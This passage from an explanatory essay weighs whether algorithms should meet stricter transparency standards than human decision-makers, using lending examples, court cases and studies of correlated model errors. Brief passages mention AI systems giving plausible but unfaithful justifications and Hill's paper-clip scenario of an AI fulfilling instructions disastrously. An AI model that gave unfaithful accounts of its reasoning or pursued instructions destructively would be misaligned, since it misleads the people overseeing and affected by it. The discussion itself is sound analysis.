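# Transparency and explainability of algorithms compared with human decisions

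## What can be disclosed about a decision

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or treatment. People used to make these decisions alone. In many places algorithms now advise the person deciding, and in some they make the decision with no person involved. An algorithm is a set of instructions for turning an input into an output. Most of the argument is about models, which are programs that developers fit to records of past cases to predict something about a new case, such as whether a borrower will repay.

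The people affected by a decision, called decision subjects in the literature, often want to know what happened and why. Transparency means making information about a decision, or about the system behind it, available and understandable. Disclosure means releasing that information to the public, a regulator or the person affected. Arguments about how much transparency to demand of algorithms nearly always involve a comparison with people, because people make the same decisions and are also opaque. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that people can explain their actions in words while their brains remain black boxes. Demanding more transparency from an algorithm than from a person doing the same job is a double standard, which may or may not be justified.

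In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken EU data protection law by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. The court that had to enforce this ruling could not tell what the company should disclose, so it referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which recounts the case in *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

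### A refused loan

A simple invented example makes the options easier to compare. A lender uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. The model's only two inputs are whether the applicant has high debt and whether they have a record of late payments.

| | No late payments | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| **No high debt** | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| **High debt** | 0.30 | 0.80 |

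The lender refuses anyone at 0.50 or above. The applicant in this example has both problems, scores 0.80 and receives a refusal.

Either problem alone adds 0.10 to the starting probability of 0.20, but together they add 0.60. The decision is therefore hard to explain in one line, because high debt raises the probability by 0.10 for a person who has always paid on time but by 0.50 for this applicant.

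### Why a model can be opaque

A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because it is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the same distinction between functions too complicated for any human to understand and proprietary functions that a company withholds. Many people also lack the technical skill to understand what they receive, and each of these three obstacles needs a different remedy.

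Secrecy ends when the owner releases the information or a court orders its release. Owners usually resist on two grounds, trade secrets and gaming. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) defines gaming as strategic behaviour that gets decision subjects good outcomes they do not merit. Asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount might be gaming, because it improves the ratio of debt to available credit without making repayment more likely. Lipton cites this as a real weakness of credit scores. Paying off debt in order to qualify is not gaming. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both grounds are sometimes sound, but warn that a decision-maker can invoke either one to hide errors or bias, so nobody should accept such claims without scrutiny. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a firm claiming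 a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs how much the customer may see.

Releasing an algorithm's code does little for someone who cannot read it. That person needs a plain-language account, training, or an expert to read the code for them. The same judgment holds that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

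Complexity is harder to deal with, because even the people who built a large neural network (a model made of many layers of simple calculations) may not understand how it reaches its decisions. Publishing the model or teaching people statistics will not help. The lender's remaining options are to use a simpler model, or to keep the complex one and add an explanation afterwards.

### Interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and faithfulness

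An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it computes its output. The lender's table is an example. Under a strict test that Lipton calls simulatability, a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A model's size matters more than its type under this test. A very deep decision tree, a long branching series of yes-or-no questions, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Rudin, who favours interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, thinks no single definition can serve every field, because what people can follow depends on the subject and the data.

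A post-hoc explanation is produced after the output it explains, either by a separate method or by the system itself. Some are feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for the output. Others are counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Lipton also classes the reasons people give for their own decisions as post-hoc explanations.

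The faithfulness of such an account is how closely it matches what actually produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose the lender's letter blames the refusal on a short employment history. The applicant may well find this reasonable, but if the model has no input for employment, the explanation is entirely unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending and believes the explanation given for it. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses some information. They find it more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or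 kind of case.

Sources define explainability, interpretability and transparency in conflicting ways. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, assigns "how" a system reached a decision to explainability and "why" to interpretability. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, does the reverse, using interpretability for how the model functions internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision. NIST uses transparency to mean the availability of information about a system, while Lipton uses it to mean an understanding of the mechanism. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found three incompatible conventions in the research literature, one of which treats interpretability and explainability as synonyms. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) later added footnotes to their chapter in *AI-aided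 Decision-Making in Education*, acknowledging that they had used a published definition of interpretability for "explainability" and had reversed Lipton's scheme.

### Six kinds of disclosure and their audiences

As de Laat (2017) insists in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, a call for transparency has to specify what the decision-maker should disclose and to whom. The four most important audiences are the decision subject; the professional user, such as a loan officer, doctor or judge, who works with the model's output; the auditor, such as a regulator or a court's expert, who examines the system on behalf of others; and the public, including journalists and researchers. Cofone and Strandburg add commercial competitors, who may copy a disclosed model or build a better one.

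In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Diakopoulos reports on a 2015 workshop where about 50 people from the news media and academia identified five categories of information to disclose: the presence of an algorithm, the human involvement behind it, its data, the model itself, and the accuracy of its inferences. All five concern the system in general, and the reasons for a particular decision are a sixth category.

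At a minimum, a lender can disclose that it used an algorithm. This mainly helps the applicant, but it also helps reporters and regulators, who cannot examine a system they do not know exists. A refused applicant who learns that a model produced the score knows to ask what data it used and whether a person will review the decision, but still does not know why the model produced that score.

Developers can also disclose a model's purpose and its target, which is the quantity they built it to predict. Choosing a target takes judgment. De Laat gives the example of university admissions, where "fit for education" is a subjective label that may carry prejudice against women before modelling starts. Auditors and the public can debate such choices without knowing any mathematics. Professional users also need to know the target, or they may misinterpret the score. Our applicant would learn that 0.80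 is an estimate of default risk, not a judgment of character, and that the lender chose the cut-off of 0.50. A lender willing to take more risk could have set it at 0.85 and made the loan.

Information about training data, the past cases developers used to fit the model, is mainly useful to auditors and researchers, who can check whether a group is missing from the records or whether the records contain more errors about that group. Releasing the data to everyone could expose past borrowers' private details, which is one of de Laat's reasons for reserving full access to oversight bodies. A summary of where the data came from is less risky. The applicant gains little from either, except perhaps a suspicion that the lender's past customers were different from them. The applicant's own file is more useful to them because it may contain a mistake that changed the decision. If the late payments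 in it belong to somebody with a similar name, the correct score is 0.30 and the lender should have approved the application.

Test results are useful to all four audiences if they are detailed enough. Kieser and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical system that warns teachers which students will fail an exam. It classifies 930 of 1,000 students correctly, but it misses 20 of the 50 who fail, and only 30 of the 80 it flags go on to fail. A teacher who knew only that the system was 93% accurate would trust its warnings far too much. Developers often publish such results in a model card, a short document on a model's purpose, tested performance and limits. Diakopoulos compares this kind of disclosure to crash-test results, which inform car buyers without revealing how the manufacturer engineered the car.

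If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 80 of every 100 applicants with both high debt and late payments would default, and refusing them all would turn away the 20 who would have repaid. The applicant can't tell from the figure whether they are one of the 20, and the lender will have trouble finding out, because people it refuses never get the chance to repay.

The internal workings are the inputs, the weights and the code. For the toy model they fit into four cells, and an applicant with the table and the cut-off could work out exactly what went wrong and how to fix it. The same disclosure for a network of many millions of parameters would not help the applicant understand the decision. Auditors can learn more than the applicant about a complex model, because they can run it on pairs of invented applicants who differ in a single respect, such as race, and compare the results. Diakopoulos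 proposes that governments let the public submit such test cases to official algorithms. This would not require releasing any code, and he considers full release of source code excessive in most cases.

Finally, the lender can give reasons for an individual decision. These are most useful to the decision subject, but a loan officer also needs them, for instance to notice that the late payments all date from a stay in hospital. "High debt and late payments" would be a faithful reason here. A counterfactual explanation would be more practical. The lender could tell the applicant that with only one of these two problems, the probability would have been 0.30 and it would have approved the loan. The applicant cannot undo a late payment, but would then know that paying off the debt would be enough under the present model. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation for the Austrian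 customer, saying that it could be appropriate to state how far different personal data would have changed the result.

Current disclosure serves some audiences better than others. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI, which produces text or images. Only 28% of end-users said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of the people who build such systems and 49% of policymakers. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks, and choosing a chatbot is different from being refused a loan, so the exact figures will not apply to people in the second position. It is still believable that builders are better served than end-users, because builders largely decide what to document.

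### Where the positions part

Most of these disclosures have a rough equivalent for a human loan officer. The lender can say that an officer made the decision, describe the officer's instructions and, given enough cases, count the officer's mistakes. It cannot publish the officer's internal workings. The reasons the officer gives a refused applicant are a post-hoc explanation, and nobody has checked whether they match how the officer decided.

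Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a choice between a diagnostic tool that errs 2% of the time but gives no explanations and a physician who errs 15% of the time but can explain every decision. They expect most people to hesitate to use the tool, but they offer no data for this, and people who accept the prediction disagree about whether the hesitation is wise. In lending, should an applicant be able to demand more explanation of a model's decision than of a loan officer's? If tests show that the model makes fewer mistakes, does the lender still owe the applicant reasons? May a lender use a complex model with an explanation attached when a simple one would do? Would published error rates and data protect applicants better than individual explanations? The answers depend partly on values, and partly on how accurately explanations reflect the way people and models reach decisions, whether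 explanations help anyone decide better, and what disclosure laws have achieved so far.

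## The case for one standard for people and machines

When a loan officer refuses an applicant, the applicant can ask for reasons, but nobody expects the officer to describe what went on in their brain. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that the applicant should get the same sort of answer when a model makes the decision, and is not generally entitled to more. The paper suggests that people hold algorithms to too high a standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

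Zerilli and colleagues think there should be a legal right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, partly because nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its basis. They dispute only the form the explanation should take, and object to proposals that treat a view of a system's internals as the ideal. One example is a set of 2017 draft recommendations from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, which raised the possibility of systems that illuminate "the cognitive processes leading to" their conclusions. As far as Zerilli and colleagues know, no human decision-maker has ever had to provide anything like that.

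### The argument in premises

Evidence can settle the premises marked as factual. The others are judgments about what decision-makers owe people.

1. The reasons that judges, officials and loan officers give do not reveal the mental process behind their decisions. (Factual)
2. Such reasons are still good enough to justify a decision. (Value judgment)
3. Developers can get comparable reasons from opaque models. (Factual)
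4. A person and a machine doing the same job should meet the same standard, unless some difference between them justifies a different one. (Value judgment)
5. No difference between them justifies asking for a model's internals as a general rule. (Partly factual, since it depends on matters such as how easily people can correct a machine's bias)
6. Therefore, demanding a model's internals when nobody demands a person's is an unjustified double standard. (Conclusion)

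Equal treatment alone does not lead to this conclusion, because society could also equalise the standards by demanding far more of people. Zerilli and colleagues rule this out because they hold that ordinary human reasons are already good enough. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, and Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reject the argument.

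### The reasons people accept from each other

Someone who has spent months deciding whether to change career can usually explain the choice in a few sentences, by naming which of three or four factors mattered most. Zerilli and colleagues think official decisions about bail, parole or a town's water supply have the same structure. Officials cannot justify a decision by personal taste, as a private person can when they decide not to move to Auckland because they don't like it. But in both cases the explanation states what the person believed and what they wanted to achieve.

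Statutes, precedents and rules of evidence constrain judges more than almost any other decision-maker, but much of what judges do cannot be inspected. Appeal courts interfere with a judge's discretion only within narrow limits. They also hesitate to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, because the trial judge saw the witness in person. A sentencing judge may state how much weight each factor received, but this does not show how the judge arrived at those weights. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-dressed young applicant than an unshaven one. They also cite psychological research suggesting that people are often wrong about their own motives.

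These examples are stronger evidence that institutions tolerate opaque judgment than that they should. Zerilli and colleagues themselves say that judges' wide discretion could seem to conflict with the principles of open justice. The case of the unshaven applicant might be a reason to check loan officers more closely.

### Dennett's three stances

Zerilli and colleagues draw on three "stances" to explain why ordinary reasons are the right kind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished these stances in *Intentional Systems* as strategies for explaining and predicting what something does. Zerilli and colleagues apply them to Mary, who decides to stay at home on a Saturday night.

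The physical stance explains Mary's decision through physics and chemistry, down to the electrochemical signals in her neurons. The design stance looks at how the parts of a thing work together, as an anatomist or engineer would, and describes what different systems in Mary's brain did as she made up her mind. The intentional stance treats her as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. She believes she spent too much last week, and she wants to save for a home.

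Almost anyone, including Mary, would give the last of these explanations. Zerilli and colleagues hold that justifying an action means giving reasons for it, and reasons belong to the intentional stance. A friend could dispute Mary's reason by pointing out that one cheap evening out would hardly delay the purchase, but nobody could argue in this way with a record of billions of neurons. Everyday explanations are also selective, and they usually address why one thing happened instead of another, such as why Mary stayed in instead of going out. A refused applicant likewise wants to know why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and a complete technical account could make the answer hard to find.

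Dennett's main example was a chess-playing computer. The best ones had already become too complex for their designers to predict by following the program, but a human opponent could often predict their moves by assuming that the machine wanted to win, knew the rules and would choose the best move. Dennett only had to claim that treating the computer as if it had beliefs made its behaviour easier to predict, not that it really had them. Zerilli and colleagues extend this argument to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They conclude that explanations resembling human reasons should be enough for these systems too.

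Dennett also thought that people could switch stances to suit their purpose. An opponent would use the intentional stance, someone redesigning the computer the design stance, and someone repairing it the physical stance. This supports Zerilli and colleagues' argument about the refused applicant, but less so their argument against an auditor who asks for a model's internals to find a fault.

### Getting reasons from a model

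Zerilli and colleagues rely on methods that probe a model from outside, by running test cases through it and studying how it behaves around the decision being explained. To present the results, they borrow four styles of explanation from Binns and colleagues. Binns and colleagues illustrated these styles with a driver who did not qualify for a car insurer's cheapest tier.

| Style | What the insurer could tell the driver |
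|---|---|
| Input influence | Your age and experience lowered your predicted risk of an accident, and your night-time trips raised it. |
| Demographic | 26% of drivers who regularly travel at night qualified for the cheapest tier. |
| Case-based | A similar past customer, who made 25% of her trips at night, had an accident in the following year. |
| Sensitivity | You would have qualified if 10% or less of your driving had taken place at night. |

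Zerilli and colleagues think the input-influence and sensitivity styles come closest to human reasons. The input-influence style is a feature attribution, which they compare to a judge's sentencing remarks. The sensitivity style is a counterfactual explanation, as in the Austrian case. The demographic figures are less like reasons, because the driver cannot tell from them how the model treated their record.

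### Zerilli's predictive test

An explanation in one of these styles is comparable to a human reason only if it tracks what the model does. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) proposes a test. The explanation should let people predict the system's outputs, including for new inputs, significantly better than chance and at least as well as the reasons people give predict human decisions. Zerilli reasons that if a factor really explains a decision, the same factor should lead to the same result when events are replayed. The explanation must also be brief, since someone could predict a model perfectly by running a copy of it and still have no idea why it behaves that way.

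The invented lender from earlier could pass this test with an incomplete explanation. Its model refuses only applicants who have both high debt and late payments. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 30 have both problems, 10 have only late payments and 60 have no late payments. If the lender's letters give late payments as the sole reason for refusal, a reader who applied that rule would predict 90 of the 100 decisions correctly. Someone who guessed that every applicant gets a loan would be right 70 times. If a reader could predict 85 of a human loan officer's decisions from the officer's stated reasons, the lender's letters would pass the test, even though they omit the debt, which is the only thing the refused applicants could have changed.

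Zerilli admits that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully the reasons people give reflect their motives, so models have no numerical standard to meet. Zerilli nevertheless sees no basis for expecting models to do worse, because they are unlikely to be more complex than human brains and are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. This is plausible for the kind of model Zerilli discusses, such as a credit scorer that developers train on labelled past cases, but it is a much riskier assumption about a chatbot that writes its own justifications.

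An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well without being faithful to how the model works. Zerilli describes a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores accurately even though race was not an input. Zerilli calls this somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it picks up a real correlation. But it could mislead a defendant into complaining that the tool used race, and the agency could truthfully reply that it did not.

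Zerilli accepts that some situations call for a deeper explanation, such as when engineers need to repair a malfunction, when the available explanation does not predict reliably, or when the model's reason makes no sense to anyone. For example, one medical system rated pneumonia patients with asthma as more likely to recover, probably because doctors had treated such patients more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that asthma had lowered a patient's risk score could not have judged whether to trust the score.

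### Why they think machine bias is easier to correct

Bias is an obvious possible reason to hold machines to a stricter standard than people. In response, Zerilli and colleagues distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic bias. Intrinsic bias lies in a system's design, structure or rules of operation, or comes from inputs that permanently change them. Extrinsic bias comes from inputs that leave the system unchanged, so correcting the information removes it. A loan officer's lifelong prejudice against an ethnic group is intrinsic, while a bias that comes from reading a false report about an applicant is extrinsic.

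They argue that human prejudice is often intrinsic, because it is rooted in emotions such as fear and tends to survive contrary evidence. Machines have no emotions, and most of their bias comes from poor data. For instance, a face recognition system that learned mostly from white faces might reject an Asian person's passport photo because it wrongly classifies the eyes as closed. Developers can fix this by training the system on more varied faces, although copyright law sometimes restricts their access to better data.

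Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that other cases are harder. Police records can reflect past discrimination, and adding records from more ethnic groups will not remove it. Developers can also build their own assumptions into a design. Zerilli and colleagues say they are assuming that this affects machines less than social conditioning affects people.

Training permanently changes the weights inside a neural network, as they explain in the same paper, so bias learned from training data seems to be intrinsic under their own definition, which weakens the distinction. Their practical point may still hold, because developers can retrain a model and run the same test cases before and after, which an employer cannot do with a prejudiced loan officer. But somebody has to discover the bias first, and that is difficult without access to the data or detailed test results.

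### Setting the standard by the stakes

Zerilli and colleagues argue that the stakes of a decision should determine how much scrutiny it gets. Parole decisions would need regular performance reviews whether a person or a machine made them, while certification might be enough for a system that recommends films. Some people think algorithms need stricter rules because one algorithm can affect millions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that high stakes justify closer scrutiny of both people and machines. To the objection that nobody can fine or dismiss an algorithm, they answer that penalties exist to counteract bad motives, which machines do not have. That is true of machines, but the companies that build and sell them can have motives to cut corners.

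They allowed one exception. If algorithms became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, regulators would probably be justified in holding them to a higher standard, because there would be little reason to adopt machines that were no better than people. They did not think this justified stricter demands for explanation, since to their knowledge nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people.

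### The House of Lords recommendation

The practical worry for Zerilli and colleagues is that strict demands for transparency will keep useful systems out of the fields that need them most. They cite *AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee, which called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee said this might mean delaying the use of deep neural networks for particular purposes. It also wanted regulators in safety-critical areas to be able to require more transparent systems, even if they were somewhat less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that human decision-makers could not meet such a standard either.

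The objection is stronger against the demand for transparent systems than against the proposed delay. The committee wrote in *AI in the UK* that full technical transparency would often be unhelpful, and that explainability would usually serve citizens better. It did not define a "full and satisfactory" explanation. If the insurer's sensitivity explanation would count, the committee and its critics disagree little, and developers would have to wait only when they could not produce even that kind of explanation for a model.

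The government was also wary of the recommendation. The Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) warned that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the use of AI and deny patients an important part of their care. The health department preferred counterfactual explanations and accounts of how an algorithm weighs its inputs, the two styles that Zerilli and colleagues favour. *Explaining AI in practice*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to choose an appropriately explainable model but also covers tools for extracting explanations from less interpretable ones.

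## The case for a stricter standard for machines

Zerilli and colleagues knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh make that argument in a reply. Engineers can often describe how a program works far more precisely than neuroscientists can describe a brain. Both sides agree that important decisions should be as transparent as they reasonably can be. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that if algorithms can reasonably be made more transparent than people, we should demand more transparency from them by default.

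### Design faults

Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 that crashed in October 2018 (their paper gives the year as 2017), killing 189 people. An automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor to measure the plane's angle. The sensor malfunctioned, and the system responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down. The kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues prefer would say that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. It would leave out the fact engineers most needed to know, that a single faulty sensor could have this effect.

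Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour sometimes needs a design explanation too. For example, people with coprolalia, a symptom of certain neurological disorders, swear involuntarily, and the disorder explains the swearing better than any wish to insult someone. But in practice, engineers can often trace an algorithm's decisions to its software and change that software, whereas nobody can yet trace most human decisions to the wiring of the brain or easily change that wiring. People are therefore more responsible for what their algorithms do than for what other people do, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think this justifies the higher standard. They allow exceptions, for instance if the standard would keep a powerful but opaque system out of a field where it could bring a breakthrough.

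Defenders of a single standard have a good answer to the Boeing case. Zerilli later accepted that repairing a malfunction takes a deeper explanation, and crash investigators also look into a pilot's training, health and hours of rest. The case supports a thorough investigation when something goes wrong, whether a person or a machine caused it, but it doesn't show that every routine decision by a machine needs one.

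The stability system was also conventional software, so an engineer could have seen from the design that it depended on one sensor. Learned models are harder to inspect. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) explains that people can see every operation in a neural network, but there are too many to survey and each one means little by itself. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Developers generally find such mistakes by extensive testing, because they do not understand the system well enough to predict them.

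Even so, people choose a learned model's inputs, target and training data, and the checks around it. Suppose the invented lender gets its record of late payments from a single credit bureau and never verifies it. A description of the lender's process would reveal this weakness even if the model were a network nobody could follow. So the Boeing argument applies to the choices developers make, but much less to a model's weights. It mainly supports disclosure to regulators, investigators and engineers, not to the people subject to the decisions.

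### Features that match no human concept

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that for some models, nobody can give the kind of reasons people give for their decisions. They imagine a neural network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 inputs, each the colour of one pixel. The network combines these inputs into intermediate features. Some may correspond to an edge or a colour pattern, but another might be x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, which people cannot interpret.

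Neither of the explanation styles that Zerilli and colleagues favour seems to help here. An input-influence explanation would be that this meaningless quantity was high. A sensitivity explanation might be that the network would have detected a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but that could be false of the next picture. Dennett held that attributing beliefs to a system explains its behaviour only if it helps people predict that behaviour reliably, and these attributions would not. A separate program could translate the quantity into familiar terms, but Günther and Kasirzadeh object that nobody could check the translation, because nobody understands the quantity itself.

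The argument is much stronger for image recognition than for lending. A lender's inputs have ordinary meanings, so the lender can give a truthful counterfactual explanation however the network processes them. Zerilli's predictive test also offers a partial check on translations, because it does not require anyone to interpret an internal feature. People are also no better than machines at explaining how they recognise a dog.

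*Justifiability and AI* (2026) suggests a different reply by distinguishing motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. Explaining a decision requires motivating reasons, but justifying it requires only normative ones, so people could trust a justifiable model that they cannot explain. Such a justification is less reassuring when two similar applicants get different answers. High debt and late payments might justify refusing one applicant, but if the model was responding to the applicant's postcode, it may approve somebody with the same debts who lives elsewhere. The refused applicant would then have a complaint about unequal treatment, even though the refusal was justified.

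Günther and Kasirzadeh recommend design explanations for models whose features nobody can interpret. These could help an expert run experiments on the model, but a record of how it computed a meaningless quantity would be useless to the person the decision affects. If that person is owed a reason, the better conclusion is that such a model should not make the decision. Buijsman would still allow the model in a supporting role if a person can explain the final decision without referring to it.

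### Unfamiliar ways of going wrong

Hill grants, for the sake of argument, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are. It could still need to be more transparent, Hill argues, because what is hidden in an AI system differs from what is hidden in a person. Human decision-making evolved slowly and works in much the same way in everyone, whereas developers build AI systems quickly, from very different data and for different goals. Some writers fear that an AI could fulfil its instructions disastrously, such as by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose to do. Hill uses this as the extreme case. Discrimination is the everyday case, because people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but a model may discriminate in new ways that are also hidden in new ways.

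Hill does not consider this a double standard. If new kinds of humans appeared whose minds varied as much and changed as fast as AI systems do, Hill would not trust them with important decisions either. If there were only one kind of opaque AI, and people had watched it long enough to find it as predictable as humans, there might be no relevant difference between the two.

Some evidence suggests that machines make unfamiliar mistakes. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) looked at photographs of faces whose expressions three commercial systems had all misclassified. The researchers easily labelled the faces themselves, although the systems failed together more often on faces that human annotators disagreed about. Hill's claim that people are uniform has less support. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found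 that discrimination against black applicants varied greatly between large US employers, so people may have similar minds but different prejudices.

The best reply to Hill is that unfamiliar risks call for evidence of safety, which need not come from an explanation. In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) argues that people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, and that using opaque AI may be ethical if they can establish trust by other means. Patients already rely on doctors whose reasoning they cannot fully follow without medical training. The comparison is imperfect because another doctor can check that reasoning, while perhaps nobody can follow a large network.

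Hill's argument gives little support for giving explanations to the people affected by a decision. Hill warns that a system's plausible reasons could hide processes that would alarm people. An expert who can test the system for unexpected behaviour is a better safeguard against this than a letter explaining the decision to the applicant.

### The same mistake at every institution

A prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants that officer sees, but if every bank buys the same model, every bank will wrongly refuse the same people. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. It happens partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that federal agencies in the United States use the same résumé-screening service.

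*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) defines outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same individuals or groups get negative outcomes from all decision-makers. Toups and colleagues illustrate the harm with three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers. If each company rejects a different pair, every candidate gets at least two offers, although each company's error rate is still 20%.

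Toups and colleagues measured how often commercial products fail on the same cases, using eleven datasets of text, speech and images. On one set of voice recordings, the three products had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7% of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but all three failed on 12.9%. All eleven datasets had more shared failures than there would be if errors were independent. When one product improved, only about 10% of its improvement was on cases that the others had all got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed.

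Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. This also counts against Hill's view that AI systems are highly diverse, at least for language models, which may resemble each other even if they differ from people.

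*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten language models on hiring. Each model chose between two invented applicants, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. They counted that applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other candidate. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 17.3% after the further training that turns them into assistants. Among the further-trained models, it was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. The researchers attribute most of the overall rise to the models agreeing more about qualifications, which may be an improvement, but they attribute the gap between age groups to bias.

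These studies are good evidence that machines share errors, but the argument also depends on human errors varying more. Toups and colleagues tested this with 656 images of skin lesions, which two models and two dermatologists had classified. The dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'. But the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected if their errors were independent for the darkest skin tones, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest, while the dermatologists' pattern did not vary significantly with skin tone. Two people and two models are too few to show how humans and machines compare in general.

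*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the best reply to the scale argument. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Human employers make correlated errors too, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating people with foreign accents. A single algorithm might make discrimination easier to detect, because its ranking directly determines who gets hired.

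Hedden and Raghavan think monoculture's loss of information is a more serious problem. Raghavan helped identify it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, a 2021 paper with Kleinberg. When two firms each hire one person, a shared algorithm may be more accurate than either firm's own method, so both firms prefer it. But the two people they hire can still be worse on average than if each firm had used its own method, because two independent judgments contain more information than one judgment used twice. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a single algorithm could combine many separate ones and do at least as well, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

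The argument about a fixed number of jobs applies less well to loans, because a lender can approve everyone below its risk cut-off and so has no fixed number of loans to give. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, only 0.8% of good applicants will be refused by all three. If the lenders share a model, 20% will be. However, independent lenders would also give more loans to people who cannot repay, since such a person needs only one lender to make a mistake.

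Explaining individual decisions would do little about shared errors. Each lender could accurately explain its refusals without anyone noticing that they had all refused the same people. Bone and colleagues want central regulators to run standardised audits that measure how closely different firms' biases match, which requires access to results from many firms. People would benefit from being told the name of the system that assessed them, because they could then challenge the algorithm instead of sending out more applications. Hedden and Raghavan recount the case of Kyle Behm, whom one employer after another turned down for a job. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

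### Mental privacy

Günther and Kasirzadeh mention another possible justification without developing it. People, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive forms of transparency. If a brain scan could reveal a loan officer's real motives, many people would still object to requiring one, whereas recording every calculation a credit model makes does not wrong the model. This could explain why society demands less transparency from people even when it would like more.

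Defenders of a single standard can reply that a model's lack of a right to refuse inspection is not a reason to inspect it. If ordinary reasons are enough, as Zerilli and colleagues hold, inspecting a model's internals would add little, even though it harms nobody. The privacy argument therefore needs support from another argument, such as Hill's concern about hidden dangers. Together, they support giving experts deeper access to a model than anyone could have to a loan officer's mind, but not publishing everything, because past borrowers' privacy and legitimate trade secrets still need protection.

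## The case for tested accuracy over explanation

Several philosophers think that a good test record can provide most of what people expect from explanations. As Buijsman summarises their position, people may use an opaque system even for high-risk decisions if it is reliable enough, and an explanation is at most a bonus.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the forces on it, but doctors often understand much less about why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. They also adjust treatments for patients who are older or sicker than the people in the trials, and often can't say exactly what they based the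 adjustment on.

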